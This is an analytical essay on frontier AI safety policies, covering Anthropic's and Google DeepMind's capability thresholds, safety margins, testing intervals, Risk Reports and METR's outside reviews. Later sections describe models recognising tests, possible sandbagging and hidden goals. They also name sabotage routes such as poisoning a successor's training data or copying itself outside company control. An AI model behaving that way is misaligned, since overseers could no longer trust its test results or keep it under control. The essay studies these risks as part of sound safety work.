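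Google DeepMind acknowledges that outsiders may put much more effort into bringing out a model's abilities than it puts into assessing the risk, and concludes that its tests need to be conservative. For AI research, however, it does not expect other groups to try much harder than it does. It can also look at how much its models have sped up its own work, evidence that outside testers don't have.

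A model can also become more capable after training ends, as people find better ways to prompt it and connect it to tools. Anthropic's 2024 policy left "headroom" for customers fine-tuning a model or thieves modifying a stolen one in the months after a test, but the company called these effects very difficult to estimate. It informally put improvements after training at 3x a year. At that rate, a released model would use up a remaining margin of 1.5x in a little over four months, even if its developer paused training.

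### Anthropic's sixfold margin

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic aimed to make its tests trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute it considered worrying. It would test a model after every 4x increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The 6x margin was larger than the 4x testing interval so that training could continue while staff ran the tests.

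If a test triggered and the next level's security safeguards were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue. Otherwise, it would pause training and check whether the test had been too strict. If the model really was close to the next level, Anthropic would resume training only after defining that level and putting its security safeguards in place. If the model had already crossed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and senior staff would consider deleting them.

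The 6x margin did not have to allow time for building safeguards, because the pause provided that time. Such a small margin could work in principle, but only if Anthropic was willing to stop, possibly for many months, while its competitors continued. Under its current policy, Anthropic remains free to pause but promises to delay only in certain competitive situations, for example when it has a significant lead with a highly capable model. In other situations, the margin must also allow time for building safeguards.

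### How long 6x lasts

If developers get five times as much computing each year from more and better hardware, and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 15x a year and a 6x margin lasts about eight months. But a model just below the trigger at one test can be 4x above it at the next, which leaves the developer only 1.5x. At 15x a year, that lasts 1.8 months. At 30x a year, the full margin lasts 6.3 months and the last 1.5x lasts 1.4 months.

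| Growth in effective compute per year | Basis | 6x lasts | The last 1.5x lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9x | Anthropic's 2026 illustration of ordinary progress | 9.8 months | 2.2 months |
| 12x | Anthropic's 2024 estimate, without gains after training | 8.7 months | 2.0 months |
| 15x | 5x from hardware, 3x from algorithms | 7.9 months | 1.8 months |
| 30x | Faster case for comparison | 6.3 months | 1.4 months |
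| 35x | Anthropic's 2024 estimate, with gains after training | 6.0 months | 1.4 months |
| 81x | Anthropic's 2026 illustration of a doubled rate of progress | 4.9 months | 1.1 months |

Anthropic's 2024 estimate of 35x a year covers roughly 2018 to May 2024. Anthropic got it by multiplying 4.2x from more computing, 2.8x from better algorithms and 3x from improvements after training. The first two figures came from published research, but the third was Anthropic's informal guess, and without it the estimate would be about 12x. The figures are also more than two years old. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic uses 9x only to explain what it means by doubling the rate of progress, so that figure isn't evidence of current growth.

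Doubling the growth figure from 15x to 30x a year shortens the time a margin lasts by only a fifth. In every row, the final 1.5x lasts at most a little over two months, and in 2024 Anthropic was aiming to take about a month over testing and the decision that followed. The remaining weeks would hardly be enough to build a new security system. If AI takes over enough research to double the rate of progress, each margin lasts half as long.

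The yearly averages also don't show how fast a single training run can use up the margin. Suppose the previous model was just below the trigger and the new run will reach ten times that model's effective compute in 100 days. If effective compute builds up evenly, the run passes 4x on day 40 and 6x on day 60. The developer then has 20 days between the test at 4x and the threshold at 6x, unless it stops the run.

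### Why Anthropic dropped the number

In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain "were not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer". It could not confidently predict the size of a margin with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary.

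This is a more serious problem than uncertainty about growth. A developer can measure that a new model has 6x the effective compute of an old one, but it cannot tell where 6x below the threshold is unless it also knows how much better the new model will be at, say, planning the production of a weapon. The calculations in the table are correct for effective compute, but they show how much time a developer has only if the trigger is 6x below the threshold.

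Anthropic dropped the 6x margin in the same month and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. It had found that the shorter interval made its teams put frequency ahead of thoroughness. Its latest tests had been three days late because staff were improving their elicitation.

The longer interval uses up more of the margin before the next test. At 15x a year, effective compute roughly doubles in three months, so a quarterly test would have left about 3x of a 6x margin, or five months. After six months, effective compute has grown 3.9x and less than two months remain. The extra three months use up another factor of about 2 in the inequality, so the change is worthwhile only if more careful testing roughly halves E × U, the combined allowance for test error and missed abilities. That is plausible if the hurried tests lacked basic techniques, but Anthropic did not publish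 a figure for the improvement.

Anthropic required a written case, rather than a fixed margin, to show that each model was far enough below the threshold. It also asked for informal forecasts of how much further training and better elicitation would improve test results before the next round. For automated AI research, it kept a kind of margin based on tasks. It would treat the threshold as ruled out as long as a model could not do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic aimed to have the ASL-3 security standard in place, or nearly in place, by the time a model could do them.

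A checkpoint of this kind is easier to test than a multiple of compute, and it gives staff a date to work towards. But it gives little indication of how long the model will take to get from there to the threshold, so a developer still needs to estimate the rate of progress to know whether the checkpoint comes early enough.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy no longer includes a numerical margin. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds below the one for automated research, with less demanding safeguards. These would bring back a margin in another form, but Anthropic has not specified any.

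### Google's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind has no numerical margin either. It uses test results, expert assessments and other information to set its alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than the critical levels. The margin covers progress between full assessments. If progress becomes too fast for that margin, Google can test more often or move the alert thresholds.

Google has no fixed date for its next full assessment, because the timing depends on how much a new version has changed. The value of t in the inequality is therefore unknown when Google sets the alert, so an outsider cannot calculate how far below the critical level the alert should be. The definition also does not mention the time needed to build safeguards, so an alert that comes just before the next assessment could still leave too little time to build them.

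Since at least version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, published in February 2025, safeguards have been central to most response plans that follow an alert. Google DeepMind (2025) also applies safeguards below the critical levels as part of its normal development, so they can be in place before an alert. According to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025), an earlier edition had bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council review and approve the response plan, but version 3.1 does not name these bodies.

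Gemini 3 Pro and the more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached the cyber alert threshold but, in Google's judgment, not the critical level. Because the first model had already triggered the alert, the alert could not show how much closer the second was to the critical level. To determine that, Google had to rely on its direct assessment of the critical level, which the alert was supposed to supplement.

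Google's framework also allows it to move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the risk remains acceptable and the model is still "distant" from the critical level. This makes sense if the alert was too low. But a model that reaches an alert set only marginally below the critical level should not be distant from that level, so Google would be acknowledging that it had misjudged one of the two levels. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal et al., 2025) argues that developers should agree on thresholds while designing the tests, because disputes during the final assessment do more damage. By that standard, whenever Google moves an alert, it should publish its reasons and both the old and new thresholds.

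The tracked levels that Google added in April 2026 do not solve this problem. They mark less severe harm, whereas an alert shows how soon a model may reach the critical level. For chemical and biological weapons, a model will probably reach the tracked level before the critical level, which gives some extra warning. But Google has not set a tracked level for cyber attack, the area in which both Gemini models reached the alert.

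### The cost of warning early

A larger margin means more false alarms. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict tests can restrict useful models unnecessarily and make people lose trust in the tests before a real danger appears. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it replaced its predefined tests in 2024, saying they could be too conservative and could also miss new risks.

How early a developer should act depends on how much worse it is to act too late than too early. If a month without needed safeguards is 20 times as bad as a month with unneeded ones, the expected loss is lowest when the warning comes too late in 1 case out of 21, or about 5 percent of the time. If the ratio is only 4 to 1, the developer should accept a late warning 20 percent of the time. No developer has published such a ratio, but each developer's choice of margin implies one.

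Sudden jumps in capability require a larger margin even if average progress stays the same. Suppose the typical gain between tests is 4x, and gains follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of a factor of 2. A 6x margin would be too small in 28 percent of cases. The developer would need a margin of roughly 13x to reduce that to about 5 percent. Better forecasts would allow a smaller margin, which is a practical reason to fund them.

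The evidence for jumps is limited. Anthropic's statement that abilities improved smoothly with scale is from 2024 and describes its own tests at the time. Estimated time saved nearly doubled between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, but this apparent jump may mostly reflect the difference between two product lines, because Opus 5.5 was a less capable class of model.

A jump in capability can also be too large for any practical margin to cover. Testing every model before release would still detect the jump before the public gets access, but this may be too late to prevent theft or harm from internal use. Tests during training and strong security must therefore address some of the risk that a margin cannot.

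The objection about cost is strongest when a warning immediately triggers safeguards that block legitimate users. A developer can limit this disruption by responding in steps. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed staff to begin with a cheap multiple-choice test and run the expensive tests only if the model did well. Similarly, a developer could respond to a low alert by testing more closely and building new safeguards, then put those safeguards into use at a higher alert.

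## Judging a model that tests can no longer clear

Even when a warning comes early enough, the developer has to decide what to do with the model that triggered it. Testing can show that the model has crossed the threshold, rule this out, or be inconclusive. Results for near-threshold models are often inconclusive, and the safeguards then depend on who has to prove what.

Suppose a developer requires 95 percent confidence to conclude that a model has crossed a threshold, or that it hasn't. A model with a 30 percent chance of having crossed keeps the weaker safeguards if the developer strengthens them only after showing that a model has crossed, but gets the stronger ones if the developer strengthens them unless it has ruled that out. The two rules give the same result only when the chance is below 5 percent or above 95 percent.

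The choice between the rules depends on how bad each mistake is. At the earlier ratio, where missing safeguards are 20 times as bad as unneeded ones, a developer should strengthen safeguards once the chance that the model has crossed into the next tier passes about 5 percent, which is roughly what the stricter rule does. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it can wait until 50 percent. The burden of proof also affects how hard a developer tries to find out whether the model has crossed. A developer saves money by testing badly if doubt leads to weaker safeguards, but it has a reason to build better tests if only a convincing result lets it avoid stronger ones.

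### Why the tests stop giving an answer

A test can rule out that a model has crossed a threshold only if the model fails it and a model beyond the threshold would almost certainly have passed. Suppose testers initially see a 20 percent chance that a model has crossed. They use a test that 95 percent of models above the threshold and 30 percent of those below it would pass. If the model fails, the chance falls to about 2 percent, and they can rule out a crossing. If it passes, the chance rises to 44 percent, and they still can't tell whether it has crossed.

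A year later almost every new model passes the same test, say 99 percent of those above the threshold and 95 percent of those below. A pass raises the estimated probability that a model is above the threshold from 20 percent to only 21. Researchers call such a test saturated. Harder tests would help, but the tasks that separate models near the top of a tier, such as weeks of open-ended research, take a long time to run and are difficult to grade. Developers therefore rely on the judgment of experts and of staff who use the model every day. These people notice weaknesses that no test was designed to find, but nobody knows how often they are wrong.

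Models may also recognise a test. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use even when it did not mention this in its reasoning. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this awareness, the model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions. Apollo Research, an outside tester, saw so much of this awareness that it did not reach a formal assessment in the time it had.

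For tests of ability, the corresponding worry is that a model will sandbag, or deliberately score low. Anthropic had another model grade 1,000 transcripts from Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests, and researchers checked the suspicious ones by hand. They found no explicit sandbagging, but Anthropic acknowledged that they could easily have missed a sufficiently subtle case.

### Claude Opus 4 and the precautionary use of ASL-3

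Before May 2025, every Anthropic model ran under ASL-2, the weaker of the company's two standards. When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 3.7, it concluded that the model did not need ASL-3, but warned that models in the near future might. It could not reach the same conclusion about its next model, Claude Opus 4, because its tests had not established whether the model gave dangerous help with weapons or was safely short of doing so. Anthropic released the model under ASL-3 anyway, in the first precautionary activation of the standard.

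Anthropic presented this as a proactive choice, since its policy allowed it to use a higher standard than it was sure it needed. But the policy required the company to show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold before using the lower standard, so it could not have gone back to ASL-2 while the doubt lasted. Anthropic also said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. This condition is easier to meet than the policy's, because a model can be below the threshold without being sufficiently far below it.

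Anthropic said it acted before it had a finding so that it could develop, test and refine the protections before it needed them. The drawbacks were moderate. The filters required some extra computing and occasionally blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic could take this precaution without delaying the release because the safeguards already existed. A developer that still had to build them would have had to release its model later.

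Anthropic also had to establish that Opus 4 did not need protections stronger than ASL-3. It concluded that the model did not need those required at CBRN-4, a threshold for state weapons programmes that it had added to its policy two months earlier. This was probably the easier judgment, because a model whose ability to help beginners is uncertain should be some way from giving a state programme much that it lacks. Under precautionary activation, a developer therefore has to show that a model is below the next threshold up, rather than the one in doubt. This works as long as the model is clearly below that higher threshold.

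The doubt about the lower threshold remained when Anthropic released Mythos 5 thirteen months later, but nobody had to resolve it because the company had kept the ASL-3 protections throughout. Anthropic did not take the same precaution with every model. In February 2026, Claude Sonnet 4 was the most capable model still running with only ASL-2 protections.

### The threshold of the entry-level researcher

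AI R&D-4, the threshold that Opus 4.6 came close to, was the ability to replace entry-level Anthropic researchers who work only remotely. Besides the affirmative case, a model that crossed it needed the ASL-3 security standard, which Anthropic already had in place. Anthropic had reported difficulty ruling out the threshold for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 then saturated most of the automated tests.

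| Test | Opus 4.6's result | Anthropic's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code for AI chips | 427x, with an experimental set of tools | 300x, equal to 40 hours of expert work |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 34x | 4x, the human mark |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | Best scores of 20.96 and 21.99 in two variants | 12, equal to 4 hours of human work |
| Writing a compiler for a new language | 65.83% of the complex tests passed | 90%, equal to 40 hours of human work |
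| Hard software problems | 21.24 of 45 solved on average | Half |

The chip-code result was more than double what the model achieved with Anthropic's standard tools, so the model passed the 300x mark only when the testers gave it better tools. Failing two tests does not show that the model is below the threshold unless an entry-level researcher would have passed them, and few people in their first research job could write most of a compiler in a week.

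Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its staff. When asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher in their field, 11 thought this unlikely even with three months of work on its tools. Three thought it likely with such work, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted those five directly, because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one. It reported that all five either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and it put the final count at 0 out of 16.

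The same people estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30 and 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent. They said it could not manage a week-long task with the usual ambiguities on its own, and did not understand the organisation's priorities well enough to make trade-offs. Several thought it had enough "raw power" for the job but not the taste to find simple solutions.

A count of 0 out of 16 is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the 16 were a random sample of the staff, up to 17 percent of all staff could hold the opposite view. The respondents were also judging whether the model was likely to be able to do the job, so someone who saw a 30 percent chance would have answered no. A 30 percent chance is far too high to rule out that the model has reached the threshold.

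Anthropic acknowledged much of this. It described its position as "a gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult", said that the distance to the threshold was unclear, and expected with high probability that models in the near future could cross it. It formally determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but the evidence it described fits a finding that a crossing could not be ruled out. OpenAI publicly reported a finding of that kind in August 2026, when it said that it could not rule out the Critical cyber level for its Astra model.

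### An argument about sabotage in place of a pass mark

Anthropic handled the gray zone by writing the sabotage report it had promised on Opus 4.6 to the standard of the next tier, AI R&D-4, even though it had judged that the model had not reached that tier. It had tried out the format on Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 in the summer of 2025, and METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that earlier report.

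Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 covers harm that a model causes through its own actions inside an organisation that relies on it. The model might, for instance, quietly do poor work on safety research, poison the training data of a later model or copy itself to computers outside the company's control. Anthropic examines eight such routes and concludes that the overall risk is "very low but not negligible". This conclusion depends on four general claims, which METR graded one by one in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

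| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning, according to METR | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous, consistently pursued goals | Significant issues | Mostly |
| 2. Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Yes |
| 3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
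| 4. Its limited ability to reason in secret and carry out long plans makes ambitious harm very difficult under the existing safeguards | Significant issues | Yes |

For the first claim, Anthropic cites its experience with Opus 4.5, which many people had used for important work without seeing warning signs of hidden goals. It also had Opus 4.5 examine the training tasks for anything that might reward power-seeking. No task it managed to grade scored above 18 out of 100. METR thought the changes between the two models were too large for Opus 4.5's record to give much assurance. It added that dangerous goals could also come from earlier stages of training, which the argument hardly covers.

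The second and third claims work together. A clean result is reassuring only if a model with bad goals would have been unlikely to produce one. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 percent chance that training produced dangerous goals. If the assessment would miss them one time in ten, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1 percent. If it would miss them half the time, the chance is still about 5 percent. METR's doubts were about this miss rate. It thought Opus 4.6 might behave better when it recognised a test, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed.

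METR's other main objection was that the report's main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities was a small survey of employees, which METR did not expect to catch worrying new capabilities reliably. Anthropic had written the report to avoid depending on a subjective judgment of those abilities. METR also objected that the report lacked falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could and could not do. A safety argument that relies on what a model cannot do needs evidence of those limits, and saturated tests can no longer provide it.

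METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. It fully agreed with Anthropic on five of the eight routes to sabotage and mostly agreed on the other three. However, it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model.

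### From single models to Risk Reports

Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 determination, Anthropic rewrote its policy and extended this approach to all its models. The first report under the new policy, Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), includes models used only inside the company. It covers four kinds of catastrophic risk: sabotage, automated research, known chemical and biological weapons, and novel ones. For each, Anthropic describes how the harm could happen, what its models can do and which safeguards are in place, and then gives a rating in words. Anthropic must now write such an assessment whether or not a model has crossed a threshold.

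Each rating comes with an estimate of the risk that Anthropic's models add to what other developers' models already pose, and an estimate of the risk if the whole industry had similar models and practices. The two can differ widely, and a developer that looks only at the added risk could justify almost any release that is not the first of its kind.

The February ratings were "very low" for automated research, "very low but not negligible" for sabotage and for known weapons, and "low" with substantial uncertainty for novel weapons. On research, Anthropic considered Opus 4.6 "far from being able to fully automate" the work needed in key fields. Earlier that month, it had placed the same model in a gray zone on whether it could replace a beginner. Both statements can be true because replacing all of a field's researchers is much harder, but changing the question made an uncertain case look clear.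 METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion on research, and that staff surveys are hard to calibrate.

By August all four ratings were "low". Anthropic had raised the rating for misalignment, its new name for the sabotage category, from "very low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the report, noted that Anthropic expressed less confidence in its rating for automated research because its best task-based tests had saturated.

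The argument about misalignment had grown from four claims to eight, some of them cautious. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls it only "somewhat likely" that the company's safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model had hidden bad goals that affected all its behaviour. It also lists as limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and that abilities may change suddenly with scale.

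METR reviewed the August report in two parts. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. In his newsletter thezvi, Mowshowitz wrote that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low.

The part on automated research followed on November 5, after METR had seen extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called their early warning threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the models had also crossed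 Anthropic's later threshold for dramatically faster research.

METR's two conclusions about the July models are consistent. A model can cross a threshold while the risk stays low, because risk also depends on safeguards and how people use the model. The two conclusions are the best evidence so far that a full risk argument can remain sound even if a judgment about a threshold was wrong. They are less reassuring about early warning, because METR published its view almost four months after the date it concerned.

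### The pull towards "not yet"

A developer that declares a threshold crossed must pay for the extra safeguards and may face a delay while competitors go ahead. Most of the harm from a missed crossing would fall on other people. In the example with a ratio of 20 to 1, society is better off with the stronger safeguards once the chance of a crossing reaches 5 percent. A developer that bears the full cost of unneeded safeguards but only a quarter of the harm faces a ratio of 5 to 1, so it would do best for itself by waiting until the chance reaches about 17 percent. This can happen without anyone lying, if the developer interprets each unclear result in the way that is more convenient for it.

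The staff survey shows how this could work. Anthropic went back to the five people whose answers suggested the model had crossed the threshold, and there is no sign that it questioned the other 11 in the same way. Rechecking only those five answers can lower the count but not raise it, even if every correction is honest. Employees also know how their answers could hurt the company. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, thought the whole determination violated the spirit of Anthropic's original policy. He thought the original commitments would probably have required a temporary stop to development.

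AI R&D-4 is a weak example of a burdensome threshold, however, because crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to write a document that it wrote anyway. Opus 4 is a better example for the defence, since Anthropic accepted the burdens of ASL-3 without a finding that it had to. In an exchange with the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, which thezvi reprinted, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei listed other sacrifices. The company had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but held back general release until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards, and he thought it had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. These examples show that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices for safety, but not how it would judge a threshold whose safeguards it could not yet provide.

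Defenders of the new method argue that a pass mark leaves out most of what matters. Outsiders would have learned nothing from "threshold not reached" about how Anthropic monitors its models or which of its claims are weakest, whereas METR could grade the sabotage argument line by line. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Risk Reports, but after the August edition he wrote on thezvi that he had been wrong, because Anthropic had disclosed a lot of new and partly alarming information that it could have withheld.

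But disclosure does not oblige a developer to do anything. A threshold, however crude, sets in advance what must happen when a model crosses it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi), Mowshowitz objected that the new policy calls for a "strong argument" and that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so everything depends on trust. Calvin criticised the company for giving up its promise to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

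Outside review could limit the drift if the reviewers were independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has close social ties to the companies and too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also points out that METR's access depends on company policy, and that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's November study of research speed. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, although it removed nothing.

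METR's record is better than these arrangements would suggest. It has contradicted Anthropic on the strength of the company's evidence, on the use of staff surveys and on whether Anthropic's models had crossed a warning line. Each time, it also agreed that the risk was low or very low, so nobody has yet seen what happens when a reviewer disagrees with the risk rating itself. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of the company's board, request an outside review and approve the reviewer. According to thezvi, the trust did not request one for the August report.

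## Setting the next boundary before the next tier is defined

A developer that cannot rule out that a model has reached the next tier can apply that tier's safeguards or argue that the risk is acceptable without them. Both are easier if the developer has already worked out what the next tier involves. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to do this work one tier ahead. It withdrew the promise in March 2025, two months before it first activated ASL-3, and in February 2026 it dropped its numbered series of future standards. Critics and defenders of these changes have partly been arguing about different things, because "defining a tier" can mean three different tasks.

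### What it means to define a tier

A developer can describe the threshold, which is the ability that would put a model in the next tier. It can specify warning tests, with the tasks and scores that would show a model is getting close. It can also specify the safeguards a model beyond the threshold would need, in enough detail for staff to start building them.

A developer can define a capability threshold, plan tests for it or specify safeguards without doing the other two. In March 2025, Anthropic described CBRN-4, its threshold for help to state weapons programmes, fairly concretely. A model would reach it by enabling a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to come close to matching a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. On safeguards, the company wrote only that it expected to require the ASL-4 standards and planned to explain them "in a future update". For cyber attacks,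 it planned specialised tests although it considered both the threshold and the safeguards "not clear at present". A developer can also start with safeguards, for example by working towards RAND's SL4 before deciding which ability calls for it.

If the threshold is missing, staff don't know what to test for. If the warning tests are missing, they may learn too late that a model is close to the threshold. If only the safeguards are missing, staff may be warned in time but have nothing to apply, so the safety margin has to cover the time needed to design the safeguards as well as build them.

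### Deriving a boundary in advance

A developer can work backwards from a harm to set a boundary before any model reaches it. The developer chooses the harm and an actor who might want to cause it, then asks which step that actor could not manage alone. The threshold is the model capability that would supply that step. This method requires knowledge of laboratories, weapons programmes and the people who might misuse a model, but very little knowledge of future models.

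Anthropic's 2025 weapons thresholds fit this pattern. For CBRN-3, the lower threshold, the actor had a basic scientific education, funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise, and lacked the know-how to obtain, produce or deploy a weapon. Anthropic compared what this actor could do with full access to the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. For CBRN-4, the actor already had a team of experts but lacked the skill of the best programmes in the world. A model needs much greater ability to supply that skill than to supply basic know-how.

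The boundary is sensitive to the assumptions used to set it. Suppose five teams a year would attempt a certain weapon, each would have a one-in-ten chance of completing all the other stages, and the current safeguards would not stop them. A developer that accepts one success every 20 years can then allow a model to supply the missing step in at most 10 percent of attempts, because 5 × 0.1 × 0.1 is 0.05 successes a year. The boundary rises to 25 percent with two teams and falls to about 3 percent with 15.

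Nobody knows how many such teams there are, and estimates for the other stages have to rely on a few past programmes. If each of these two figures is typically off by a factor of 3, and the errors are independent, the boundary is typically off by almost a factor of 5, so it could easily lie anywhere between 2 and 47 percent. The boundary also depends on the acceptable rate of success, which is a value judgement. Testers then have to guess which test score corresponds to a 10 percent success rate in a real laboratory.

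Anthropic acknowledged the difficulty in footnotes. It was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for the weapons it covered, and it found the comparison with 2023 hard to make in practice. It therefore kept a more specific list of worrying capabilities, which it planned to share with organisations such as government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It considered the list too sensitive to publish, so the public could read only the general description of the threshold.

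The choice of actor and harm has also kept changing. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the state programmes of CBRN-4 with threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Three months later, it changed the harm and the ability again, making the test whether a model can substitute for scarce experts. New evidence about models cannot explain all of these changes, since some concern which people and harms to worry about.

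Anthropic based AI R&D-5, its higher AI research threshold of 2025, on a rate of progress rather than an attack. A model would reach it if effective compute grew as much in one year as it would in two years at the 2018 to 2024 average rate. Anthropic put that rate at 35x a year, and squaring it gives about 1,200x, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000x. The 35x includes an informal guess of 3x for improvements after training. The rule squares any error in that guess, so if the right figure was 2x, the result would be about 550x. Anthropic has since redefined this threshold too.

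### From a promise to a plan

In its first policy, Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", as quoted in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Under a more detailed clause, the ASL-4 evaluations were due before Anthropic first trained an ASL-3 model, which in practice meant before it continued training past the point where its ASL-3 tests triggered. The same rule applied to ASL-5 evaluations and ASL-4 models, so the definitions would always stay one tier ahead of the models.

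Critics pointed out in 2023 that Anthropic could keep its promise to define ASL-4 by publishing any definition, however undemanding. One defender of the policy agreed that the ASL-4 part was only a promise to write rules later, but thought it reasonable for a company to write its rules gradually when nobody could predict far ahead.

In October 2024, Anthropic narrowed the term "ASL", which had covered both models and safeguards, to cover only safeguards. Its earlier promise to define the ASL-4 thresholds in advance depended on the idea of an "ASL-3 model", which no longer had a clear meaning. Anthropic also stopped fixing its tests in advance, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. This weakened the promise, which was mainly about tests. The company wrote that it was working on further thresholds that would require ASL-4, but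 its list of notable changes did not mention the promise.

Anthropic explicitly withdrew the commitment in version 2.1, on March 31, 2025. It wrote in the changelog that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards.

Anthropic is right that waiting for one general "level 4" makes little sense, because a model can be far more advanced in biology than in AI research. But the company could have kept the promise separately for each risk area, publishing tests for the second weapons threshold before training a model that might reach the first. The replacement only required Anthropic to review its thresholds, which it could do without publishing any new tests. Version 2.1 also set a later deadline for describing safeguards.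 Anthropic would do so as soon as feasible, and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached the relevant threshold. If it waited until then, it would have no time left to build the safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) ended the system of successive AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in February 2026, but kept the term ASL for the safeguards on existing models. Anthropic wrote that it could not give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold, or on which safeguards would then be necessary. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that the old policy specified safeguards for two levels beyond current capabilities, and the new one only for the next level. They add that Anthropic had never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards.

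The weapons thresholds show what each version supplied:

| Version | Threshold above the lower weapons threshold | Warning tests for it | Safeguards beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Promised before training ASL-3 models | Promised by the same time | No fixed measures; a general promise to define ASL-4 |
| 2.0, October 2024 | In preparation | Not fixed in advance | ASL-4 named but not described |
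| 2.1, March 2025 | CBRN-4 | Not fixed; promise withdrawn | ASL-4 expected; details postponed |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Novel weapons | Anthropic cannot yet give specific detail | Company plan: at least ASL-3 strength, over more uses. Industry recommendation: roughly RAND's SL4 |

The last row is more informative about safeguards than the one above it. Anthropic's plan is also less demanding than the ASL-4 standard it had expected to need. When it announced the change, Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Readers can now see the gap between its demanding recommendation and its more modest plan, but Anthropic has unconditionally promised only the plan. It repeated the statement about advance detail in version 3.4, in July 2026, where it also said it hopes its recommendations will become more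 specific over time.

### The dispute of May 2025

On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported in Obsolete that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises by treating a model as ASL-3 without having publicly defined ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and referred him to the October 2024 revision. After publication, the company objected that its policy did contain ASL-4 thresholds. Lovely updated the article but maintained that the original commitment had also covered "warning sign evaluations", which the policy lacked.

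An Anthropic employee responded online that the claim was false, because the policy specified CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, and the company had tested Opus 4 for both and published the results. Lovely replied that Anthropic had promised to define the evaluations before training an ASL-3 model, and that it had put off the details of the ASL-4 safeguards. Another critic pointed out that AI R&D-4 required no security beyond ASL-3. The threshold that required ASL-4 security was AI R&D-5.

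If "defined" means having described a threshold, Anthropic was right, because it had published CBRN-4 almost two months before the release. The employee's other example was poor, but CBRN-4 is enough to refute the claim that Anthropic had left the next tier entirely undefined.

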